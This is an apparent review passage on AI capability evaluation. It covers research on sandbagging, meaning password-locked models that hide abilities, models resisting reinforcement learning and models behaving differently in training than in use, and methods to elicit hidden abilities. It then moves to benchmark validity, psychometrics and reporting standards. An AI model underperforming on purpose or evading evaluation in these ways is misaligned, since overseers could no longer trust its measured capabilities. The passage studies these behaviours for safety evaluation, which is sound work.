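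At first the testers could not train the models. They tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, and looked for unusual improvements. One model, Cedar, concealed its ability on many tasks by imitating a weaker model, yet it improved less than some models that were not concealing any ability. Irrelevant prompts also raised the scores of ordinary models, sometimes by as much as sensible prompts did. The testers judged only one of the five models correctly, and Cedar was the only model they declared fit for release.

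The other model with a hidden ability, Oak, underperformed only on computer security exercises. Its "password" was a two-space indent in the text describing its tools, and it did badly with the usual four spaces. A standardised protocol would have used four spaces for every model, so the scores would have been comparable but Oak's would have been too low. Oak's ability had been hidden deliberately, but the separators that Su and colleagues varied had similarly large effects on models whose abilities nobody had hidden.

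Fine-tuning on one correct solution to a task recovered the full hidden ability of both models on that task. The testers ran out of time before trying this on Oak, so its result comes from an analysis after the game. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. In the formula above, *R* would be about 2.7, so most of the gain cannot have come from recovering the planted ability. Fine-tuning must also have taught Oak something or removed some other obstacle. The procedure also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which favours lucky results.

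Ordinary models improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. The standard test may have underestimated them, or they may have learned from the demonstration. They clearly learned from it in noughts and crosses, where most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

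Fine-tuning Cedar on science questions raised its security score by 17 points, but fine-tuning Oak on other tasks did not raise its security score. A tester who uses several tests therefore cannot assume that training a model on one will reveal what it can do on the others.

### Weaker teachers and internal edits

Taylor and colleagues took their solutions from a stronger model, which is impossible when testing the most capable model available. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover ability in mathematics, science and programming with demonstrations from weaker models. Fine-tuning was nearly enough when the teacher was only moderately weaker, but the researchers had to add reinforcement learning when it was much weaker. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing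 dumb during safety evaluations*, the combination brought models to 88% to 99% of full performance, even with an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher.

Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit weaknesses in the marking. The combination also failed if a model could tell training from ordinary use, because the model could then do well in training and underperform again afterwards.

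Internal edits have also improved since *The Elicitation Game*. Tan and colleagues corrected a single direction in a model's internal state and recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The method failed on the type of model designed to be harder to unlock. It also requires examples of the same model running both locked and unlocked, which a tester without the password cannot obtain, so for now it is better suited to studying hidden abilities than to finding them.

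### How much a fixed protocol recovers

In these experiments, explanation and demonstration recovered anywhere from none to all of the hidden ability, depending on the task, the model and the type of restriction. They worked best on multiple-choice questions with simple locks. When they failed, fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered much more.

Testers could also standardise the fine-tuning by giving every model the same examples and the same amount of training. This would reduce the risk of missing an ability, but the score would then describe a model with extra training that the buyer's version lacks. Fine-tuning also requires access that outside testers often don't have. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working, and that for open-ended research there may be nobody who can write a good example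 answer.

### Planted restrictions and ordinary misunderstandings

A few natural failures resemble password locks. Greenblatt and colleagues cite work by Perez and colleagues, who found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The models could give better answers, but whether they did depended on a detail of the prompt unrelated to the task.

A misunderstanding such as Qwen 1.5 14B's on 2-back differs from a password lock. Researchers train a password-locked model to do the task well when given the password, so it already has the complete skill and only a simple rule holds it back. Qwen may never have practised naming the letter two places back. Fine-tuning might have corrected its reading of the instructions or taught it the task, and without a password, researchers have no second score with which to tell which happened.

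Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a naturally hidden ability may be less prominent in a model than one that researchers have just trained into it. They tested this with small networks that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Networks that were locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that had first learned the task openly. They still needed few examples, but the experiment suggests that tests with the usual planted locks overstate how efficiently fine-tuning would fix some natural failures.

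These experiments could overstate or understate how well prompting works. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor fit for testing it, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, and a weak lock makes prompting look more effective than it is. But they trained their MMLU model to answer badly even after seeing a correct example. A model that has misread an instruction has had no such training and may be much easier to correct. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that unlocking a model whose hidden ability is easy to elicit is little evidence that the same method will work on a more capable one.

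In a conference presentation of *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Greenblatt and colleagues described easy unlocking as moderate evidence that models could not successfully sandbag on tasks for which testers have good demonstrations. They considered the evidence weaker when testers can only judge the model's answers and have to rely on reinforcement learning.

### When a test can support an upper limit

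Testers who want to call a model safe because it failed a test need an upper limit on its ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what they would have to establish. Two Redwood researchers led the 2024 password study.

Someone else might get more out of the model than the testers did. Redwood, like Barnett and Thiergart, accepts that sufficiently skilled testers could deal with this risk. A hundred full-time contractors could plausibly stand in for lone terrorists, but not for everyone who might improve an openly released model over several years. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as techniques improve.

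The other danger is that the model will do better in use than in the test. Testers can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, for example because the model cannot work out how to do it or because its scores follow the usual trends. Redwood judged that models at the time were barely capable of the necessary reasoning. The argument from inability is harder to make now. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning. They also found that leading models could reason explicitly about doing so when they had enough information about their training.

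If testers cannot rule out sandbagging, they have to remove it through training, and the upper limit then depends on three conditions. The training tasks must include the kind on which the model underperforms, the training must penalise underperformance, and the penalty must eliminate it. The testers trained Oak only on tasks where it was already performing as well as it could, so they did not meet the first condition.

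Training on human demonstrations can also fail to bring out a model's full ability even when the model isn't scheming. The model may already be better than the people demonstrating the task, or it may work best in a way that no person would think to show it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people could make them worse. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and there may be too few of them to change the model's behaviour. A model that can learn during a month-long job may also have abilities that never came from training, and training may be unable to bring them out.

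Planted abilities offer a way to check whether a training method works, and Redwood thinks that success with several different kinds of lock would be fairly strong evidence. A tester who trusted the resulting recovery rate could even use the formula in reverse:

$$A_u=A_l+\frac{A_e-A_l}{R}.$$

If a model's score rose from 20% to 50% and the method usually recovered 75% of a hidden ability, the estimate of its full ability would be 60%. But this estimate assumes the method recovers natural abilities at the same rate as planted ones, which none of these experiments has established. The estimate also cannot account for abilities that nobody has yet seen, because researchers can only set $A_u$ at a level they already know how to make the model reach.

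## How the validity of a test battery is established

Researchers who plant an ability in a model know what result a perfect test would give. Nobody knows this for an ordinary benchmark, so its developers have to argue from indirect evidence that its scores measure the intended ability. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. The evidence can support one interpretation of a test's scores but not another. For example, a high score on school mathematics problems is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons well in general.

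### Five kinds of evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, to show what a validity argument involves.

Evidence from content concerns whether the items cover the ability and require little else. GSM8K's developers describe its difficulty as a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each every problem requires. The problems also involve arithmetic, so the developers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest building a calculator into the benchmark, because otherwise scores depend on whether the tester thought to provide one. For a language model, this check means listing everything the model must do to get the mark, including producing the required format, and then removing the demands that aren't part of the ability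 or measuring them separately.

A second source of evidence is how the model arrives at its answers. A model may get a word problem wrong because it chose the wrong operation, made a slip in the calculation or misread the question, and only some of these are failures of mathematical reasoning. Hu and Lewis's analysis of n-back errors provided evidence of this type. Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Models did considerably worse on new problems resembling those in GSM8K, which suggests they had remembered some of the original answers.

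Internal structure is how the items and tests relate to one another. If a set of items measures one ability, models that do well on half of it should also do well on the other half. If a battery reports separate scores for memory and reasoning, results on the memory tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with results on the reasoning tests.

Testers also compare scores on a test with scores on other tests. Agreement with measures of the same ability is called convergent evidence, and a weaker relation to measures of different abilities is called discriminant evidence. In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, because two tests can agree simply because they use the same method. For a language model, the methods might be multiple-choice questions, short answers checked against a key, and essays that another model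 marks.

A score should predict performance on tasks outside the test. A developer who claims that a benchmark measures programming ability can check whether models with higher scores also fix more bugs in other projects.

Much of this evidence comes from differences between models, which limits what it can reveal about underestimation. If an awkward answer format lowered every model's score by 20 points, the correlations between tests would not change, and the battery would look as valid as before. To find an underestimate that all models share, a tester has to examine the content and the answering process, or change the procedure and see whether scores rise.

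### Two repeatable results that disagree

The following scores are invented. Two models take the same test under two protocols, and each score is averaged over enough runs that chance hardly affects it.

| | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Average | 65 | 56 | 60.5 |

A laboratory that gives every model protocol 1 finds A ahead by 10 points, while one that uses protocol 2 finds B ahead by 12. Both results are repeatable, and both laboratories treat the two models identically. They cannot both be right about which model is more able, and repeating the tests will not settle the question.

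Statisticians split such scores into parts:

$$S_{mp}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_p+\gamma_{mp}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is how far a model's average lies above or below it, β is the same for a protocol, and γ is the remainder for each combination of model and protocol. Model A is 0.5 points below average and protocol 1 is 4.5 points above, which predicts a score of 60.5 − 0.5 + 4.5 = 64.5. The actual score is 70, so γ is 5.5. In the other three cells γ is the same size, positive in one and negative in two, whereas the models' averages differ by only 1 point. Differences between the models account for about 0.5% of the variance in the table, differences between the protocols for about 40%, and γ, the fit between model and protocol, for about 60%.

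Averaging over more protocols makes the comparison more reliable, but slowly. If the departures were independent and had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the difference between two models' averages over 25 protocols would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is more than B's lead. The average may also be the wrong figure to use. For a tester who wants to know what each model can do under suitable conditions, A's score of 70 is more informative than its 50, provided that the 70 reflects the ability being tested. And if all 25 protocols cut answers off too early, the average will be too low, even though it is precise.

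Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, build the effect of wording into a formal model of ability. Traditional test theory treats a score as a true value plus random error, so repeated testing approaches the true value. Jo and Wilson add a term for the wording $x_i$ of question *i*:

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

The observed result on a question is φ, the model's true accuracy on it is θ, and *s* is the amount by which the question's wording raises or lowers the observed result. A benchmark with only one wording of each question cannot separate θ from *s*, because adding 5 points to θ and subtracting 5 from *s* leaves the predicted responses unchanged. Jo and Wilson therefore generated many natural rewordings and assumed that *s* averages to zero across them.

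Seven small open models were tested on eight tasks, using both the original benchmark wording and rewordings of it. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the original differed systematically from the average over the rewordings, by as much as 15 points. The original wording sometimes raised a model's score and sometimes lowered it, with no clear pattern, so a standard wording can overestimate a model's typical performance as well as underestimate it. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which were tested on two sets of questions, the difference was at most 8 points.

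The assumption about *s* in effect defines ability, θ, as average performance over rewordings. A difficulty that remains under every rewording, such as a failure to understand the task, therefore becomes part of θ. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that their method improves reliability but does not establish construct validity.

Models can also be highly consistent on a test that has no obvious meaning for them. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires about personality, morality and social attitudes, five times in Chinese and five times in English, with fixed instructions and item order. Most models repeated themselves so closely that the researchers could identify a model from its answers. But the profiles shifted with the language and the prompt, and the share of items without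 a usable answer was 9% in Chinese and 17% in English. The researchers therefore treat the results as stable habits of response and do not attribute human personalities to the models.

### A general factor in model scores

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. In the simplest version, model *i*'s standardised score on test *j* is

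$$z_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+u_{ij}$$

where *g* is the model's standing on a general factor, λ, the loading, is how strongly the test reflects that factor, and *u* is everything specific to the test. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The researcher observes only the correlations and works backwards to the loadings.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac applied the method to public scores from March 2024. They kept 591 of 3,862 models and grouped 12 tests under four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people.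 A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

The four separate abilities did not appear. The planned factor model gave negative variances, which are impossible, for two of the four factors. The labels also fitted the correlations badly. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning along with two sets of arithmetic problems. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with those sets, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which was supposed to measure reading. Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor plus a smaller one that combined reading and knowledge. They also linked three pairs of tests that were more alike than the factors could explain. This version fitted well, but they arrived at it by exploring the same data, so it needs confirmation on other AI models.

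A strong general factor does not establish that the tests measure a general ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Language models likewise differ in size and amount of training, and an increase in either could improve several distinct abilities at once. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. A shared auxiliary demand could have a similar effect, since most of the 12 tests were multiple-choice and a model that handled that format badly would score lower on those tests. The battery also had no tests of memory or spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac think this may have inflated the factor. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training.

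### Models that are relatives

Factor analysis assumes a sample of separate test-takers. Many public models are modified copies of one another, and even a developer's small and large models usually share much of their training data and methods. Counting them all as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the effective number of cases as

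$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where *k* is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. As an illustration, if 591 models came in families of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 56 unrelated models.

Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-duplicates. In the final step, they dropped models with the same number of parameters and similar names. This would miss two descendants of one model if their names differed. They got much the same results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so the exact cut-off does not seem to matter much, but related models may remain in all three samples.

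In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) took a different precaution by resampling whole model families to calculate their margins of error. Their 53 models came from 31 families, and this method kept a large family from being counted as many separate pieces of evidence. However, family membership is only a rough guide to similarity. In the questionnaire study by Shao and colleagues, two Claude models had nearly identical profiles, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 differed clearly.

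### Whether differently named tests measure different things

Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on their models, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge tests measured different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Among the capabilities, only summarisation was distinct from the others in these rankings.

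The researchers also checked this on individual answers. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, from a single ability score per model and from a separate score for each benchmark. Prediction quality was measured on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores improved the predictions by an average of only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two tests both labelled as reasoning. The two reasoning tests were therefore, if anything, slightly less alike than the mixed pair.

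The method can detect when two kinds of benchmark measure different things. Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks measure whether it also declines harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, and using separate scores improved the predictions by 0.062. The method's failure to separate reasoning from knowledge is therefore informative. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor first, and distinct abilities can improve together from one generation of models to the next. The result is a reason not to read a model's reasoning and knowledge scores as a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but it does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same.

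Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. Campbell and Fiske designed their comparison to detect this kind of effect.

Comparing rankings can also reveal that a test measures something other than what its name suggests. BBQ is a test of social bias. A typical item says that a man and a woman often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text gives too little information to tell. A model may choose the man because of social bias or because of poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy scores agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

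Desai and colleagues gave all 53 models the questions without solved examples and with strict instructions about the form of the answer. They compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier project that had used few-shot prompts. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, which required the model to write an answer that matched the key exactly. The comparison is crude because the two projects had only three models in common, but the researchers attributed the disagreement to formatting problems and dropped the four benchmarks, even though they had administered them in the same way to every model.

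### Intelligence tests adapted for models

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) turned 11 tests from the Wechsler battery described earlier into text or image prompts, leaving out the tests that require hand movements. They gave the prompts to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and compared them with human norms. On working memory, all six models scored above the 99th percentile. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, five scored below the 1st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th.

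The tests can't measure progress when models score at the top or bottom of the human range, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a second battery, the AIQ Benchmark, with nine tests and 428 items. Some of its number sequences are up to 1,600 items long, whereas the Wechsler sequences stop at eight or nine. The table shows some results for three of the six Gemini models they tested.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
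|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Matching a string of digits | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Balance puzzles in words | 46.2% | 87.2% | 97.4% |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing visual patterns | 28.9% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 53.1% | 79.6% |

The balance puzzles are the part of the battery best designed for testing validity. The solver works out which shapes would balance a scale, and the equations are the same in words and in pictures. If both versions measured only algebra, a model should do equally well on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18 points higher on the word version, so its picture score probably understated its algebra ability. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture favours language over images. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on both versions, which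 makes a fixed architectural limit less likely. Its scores were so close to 100%, however, that the puzzles could not detect a small difference.

The evidence for the other labels is weaker. In the digit-matching test, which the battery counts as a measure of working memory, the model sees a string of digits and picks the identical string from four options. As in the n-back task, the original stays in the prompt, so the model does not have to remember it. The test may well measure accuracy over long texts, but calling that working memory requires an argument about how the model does the task.

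The two vocabulary tests also gave different results. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at the 9th percentile on the Wechsler version and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the 99th, but on the AIQ version they scored 95.7% and 96.7%. The AIQ version is multiple-choice, and rare words were no harder for the models than common ones, so it could hardly have distinguished the two. A buyer who looked only at the AIQ version would have missed whatever made Flash do so badly on the Wechsler.

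As evidence that the new battery works, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that accuracy fell as the intended difficulty of the items rose on every test except vocabulary, which supports the ordering of the items. They also report that the distribution of average scores approached the bell curve familiar from human testing as they added harder items. But they obtained that distribution by repeatedly resampling the answers and averaging them, and such averages tend towards a bell curve almost whatever the test measures. They present no factor analysis and no comparison with performance outside the battery. They caution that a task may depend on different mechanisms in models and in people, and that similar scores are no reason to assume a similar structure.

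### Predicting performance on new tasks

*Scales++* and *General Scales* approach validity by examining what each question demands of a model. According to *Scales++* (2025), the General Scales method has 18 written rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science, and GPT-4o rates every question from 0 to 5 on each. The train question at the beginning would get a low rating for quantitative reasoning and a rating near 0 for scientific knowledge. Once a model has answered many rated questions, researchers can estimate the level of each demand it can usually meet and use these estimates to predict whether it will answer a new question correctly.

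*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that benchmark averages are poor predictors of whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, even one from the same benchmark. It reports that its own method predicts success well, both on unseen questions from familiar benchmarks and on new tasks and benchmarks. The results on new benchmarks are more valuable evidence, because a predictor that had only learned the quirks of one test would fail on them. The method's ratings can also help check a test's content by showing that a supposed reasoning test mainly demands knowledge.

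The predictor can be accurate even when the scores underestimate a model's capability, because it learns from scores obtained under particular protocols. If those protocols cut off long answers, it will correctly predict failure on questions that need long answers, as long as the next tester cuts them off too. Making predictions under one protocol and checking them under another would better test whether the estimates describe the model.

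### Whether validity carries over from people

Critics of adapted tests object that the tests were validated on people. A reading test may predict how well a pupil will cope at university because of how people learn, and the same relation may not hold for a language model. The objection is clearly right about norms and cut-offs, such as the pass mark in the dementia test that Dayan and colleagues gave to chatbots. Researchers can respond by collecting the evidence again with models as the test-takers.

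In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, to check the tests' reliability and validity. Rephrasing the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed the models' answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

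Scores on different questionnaires were related as theory predicts. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But when Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, and recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black people who were moving house, the models that appeared less sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show more bias. They suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

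The agreement between the questionnaires is itself uncertain. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant by the usual two-sided test, and four of the models were versions of Gemma 3 and four were versions of Qwen 2.5. The team also used only one practical task for each questionnaire. Even so, the study illustrates how a test can pass a convergent check and fail a predictive one. A researcher who had run only the convergent check would have declared the questionnaires valid for models.

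These questionnaires ask for opinions, whereas ability tests ask the test-taker to perform a task, so the gap between a score and later behaviour may be smaller for ability tests. A correct solution shows that a model can solve that equation, but the claim that its score reflects mathematical reasoning in general still needs separate evidence.

Establishing validity afresh for language models is difficult in a way that human testing is not, because nobody has settled what a sample of models would be. Jung and colleagues decided against factor analysis for this reason. Some researchers, including Ilić and Gignac, treat each model as one person. Others treat a model as a whole population and create individuals by telling it to play different characters, so the result may depend on the characters they choose. Serapio-García and colleagues took this second approach and found that a personality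 test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Two other teams used factor analysis on personality tests and found factors that did not match those in people.

The reply to the critics is therefore sound in principle, and the separation of refusal from over-refusal is an example of it working. Those tests were written for models, with a clear prediction about how they should relate. Most of this work has not yet been done for the adapted intelligence tests. Checking whether a score predicts performance on real tasks avoids part of the sampling problem, because it does not require models to have the same mental structure as people. It still requires enough unrelated models to distinguish a relation from chance.

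### What 445 benchmark papers left out

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers provide such evidence. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

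| What the papers reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability or property measured | 78.2% |
| Some argument or evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Margins of error or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly every paper had a weakness. Almost half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so two benchmarks with the same name might reasonably measure different things. The ability was described as a combination of several parts in 61.2% of the papers. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately, since a total score can hide which part a model lacks.

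Items were often chosen for convenience. Of the papers, 12.3% used only data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% used such data in part. Bean and colleagues point out that mathematics problems from an exam without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on them would not predict success with larger numbers, so a benchmark built from them could overestimate a model's ability.

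Other choices can lead to underestimates. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, and 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring. Earlier experiments showed how much both can lower a capable model's score. Bean and colleagues advise developers to test separately whether a model can produce the required format, to allow retries, and to check whether its errors come from lacking the ability in question or from something else.

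The review is limited evidence about current practice. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and the two people who assessed a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 53.4% figure also reflects a lenient standard, because it includes papers whose authors argued that their tasks were realistic without testing whether the scores predicted anything.

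## What published studies disclose and what the guidelines require

Bean and colleagues reviewed papers that introduce benchmarks. Many more papers test an existing model on a practical task, such as diagnosing a patient or marking an essay, and doctors, teachers and lawyers may learn from them what AI can do. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor examined which models these papers test and how much the papers report about the test.

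### How far the tested models lag behind

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". A language model screened the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model and reported a numerical result.

To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. If a paper's best model has an index score of $E_{\text{tested}}$ and the researchers tested it on date *d*, the gap is

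$$G=E_{\text{best}}(d)-E_{\text{tested}},$$

where $E_{\text{best}}(d)$ is the score of the best model available to the public on that date. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

Using the test date is fairer than using the publication date, because researchers cannot test a model that does not exist yet. But only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

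The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption. The median is 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. For the 746 papers that stated a test date and could be placed on the index, the median was 3.52. This figure doesn't rely on assumed dates, but these papers may not be typical of the rest. In medicine, for example, 28% of full texts gave a test date, compared with 5% in programming. There is therefore good evidence that the typical paper tests a model some way behind the best, but weak evidence of how far behind.

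Papers that mention only "ChatGPT" may also inflate the gap, because the main analysis counts them as testing GPT-3.5 Turbo. It classifies 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead inferred the version from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

The gap grew by about 4 points with each publication year, while the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year. The models researchers used therefore improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best available ones.

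### Missing details

Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and medical papers made up a larger share of these than of the whole collection. The table shows how many papers reported each detail, counting only those to which it applied.

| Detail | Share of full texts reporting it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
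| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The reasoning figure comes from 524 papers on models that can reason before answering. Only 2.2% of abstracts, which are all that many people read, gave this detail. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose slightly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

Leading journals do better on some details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in top medical journals. Of these papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% addressed the randomness of the model's answers. Without these details, readers often could not repeat the test.

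The missing details matter more when a paper draws a broad conclusion. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that gives a small model a bare question, with no reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably assume that this conclusion also applies to much more capable systems.

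They illustrate how such limitations might compound on SWE-bench Verified. If a test has nine shortcomings and each reduces the model's score by 5%, the score falls to 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what it could have been. In their example, nine larger losses reduce the score from 80.8%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6 with strong settings, to a hypothetical 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and all three also involve a change of model. Multiplying the losses assumes that they are independent, but a good scaffold might make up for a poor prompt.

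### Old models and wrong conclusions

A paper that tests an old model, such as GPT-4o, may report an accurate score that misleads only readers who apply it to newer systems. Missing details do not prove that a test was bad, since the researchers may have turned reasoning on without saying so.

Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not repeat any of the experiments, so they cannot say whether a newer model or better settings would have changed a particular paper's conclusion. They also do not know why researchers chose the models they did, though cost, limited access and slow publication are all possible reasons.

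They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions would. The difference was −0.29 points, slightly in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. This result counts against the suspicion that old models are responsible for many of the negative findings. However, the papers covered very different tasks, and on some of them a newer model could still succeed where an older one fails.

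### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for authors who report what a model can do. Its three core items are the exact version of the model, the level of capability the paper claims to describe, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that most authors could cover these in two sentences. For example, an author might write, "We tested the July 2024 release of GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning mode. Our conclusions apply to low-cost models of this kind, not to the most capable systems."

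Where relevant, authors would also report the date of the test, the prompting strategy, the tools and scaffold, and the settings that control randomness. Medical journals already have checklists for clinical trials of AI and for models that predict a patient's outcome, but these omit some of this information. Gringras and Salahshoor would prefer to add their items to the existing checklists and use VERSIO-AI on its own only for studies that no other checklist covers. They suggest that journals ask for the three core items when authors submit a paper, and that funders pay for access to better models.

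The checklist is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat the audit in 2028, though they accept that showing the checklist caused any improvement would require a separate study.

Disclosure helps readers limit a conclusion to what the researchers tested, but it does not improve the test. If researchers report a confusing prompt word for word, readers can see why the score may be too low, but they still don't know what score a clear prompt would have produced.

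### What should be the same for every model

Official guidance deals more directly with how to run a test. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for independent organisations that use existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

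The Network treats producing answers and scoring them as separate steps. Testers should always score every model by the same criteria, with the same graders, so that differences in scores do not come from the marking. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on whether they need equal conditions or each model's best performance. The Network points out that when testers need best performance, a poor result with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

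The rule about scoring needs care, because in the experiments by Hua and colleagues one rigid method, applied to every model, badly underestimated some of them. Testers should therefore keep the standard of correctness the same and check that the scoring method identifies correct answers from every model. The Network advises testers to compare automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample. It also lets them refine the marking criteria for open-ended answers after seeing some early responses, though they would then have to mark all the models by the revised criteria.

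### Elicitation experiments and overfitting

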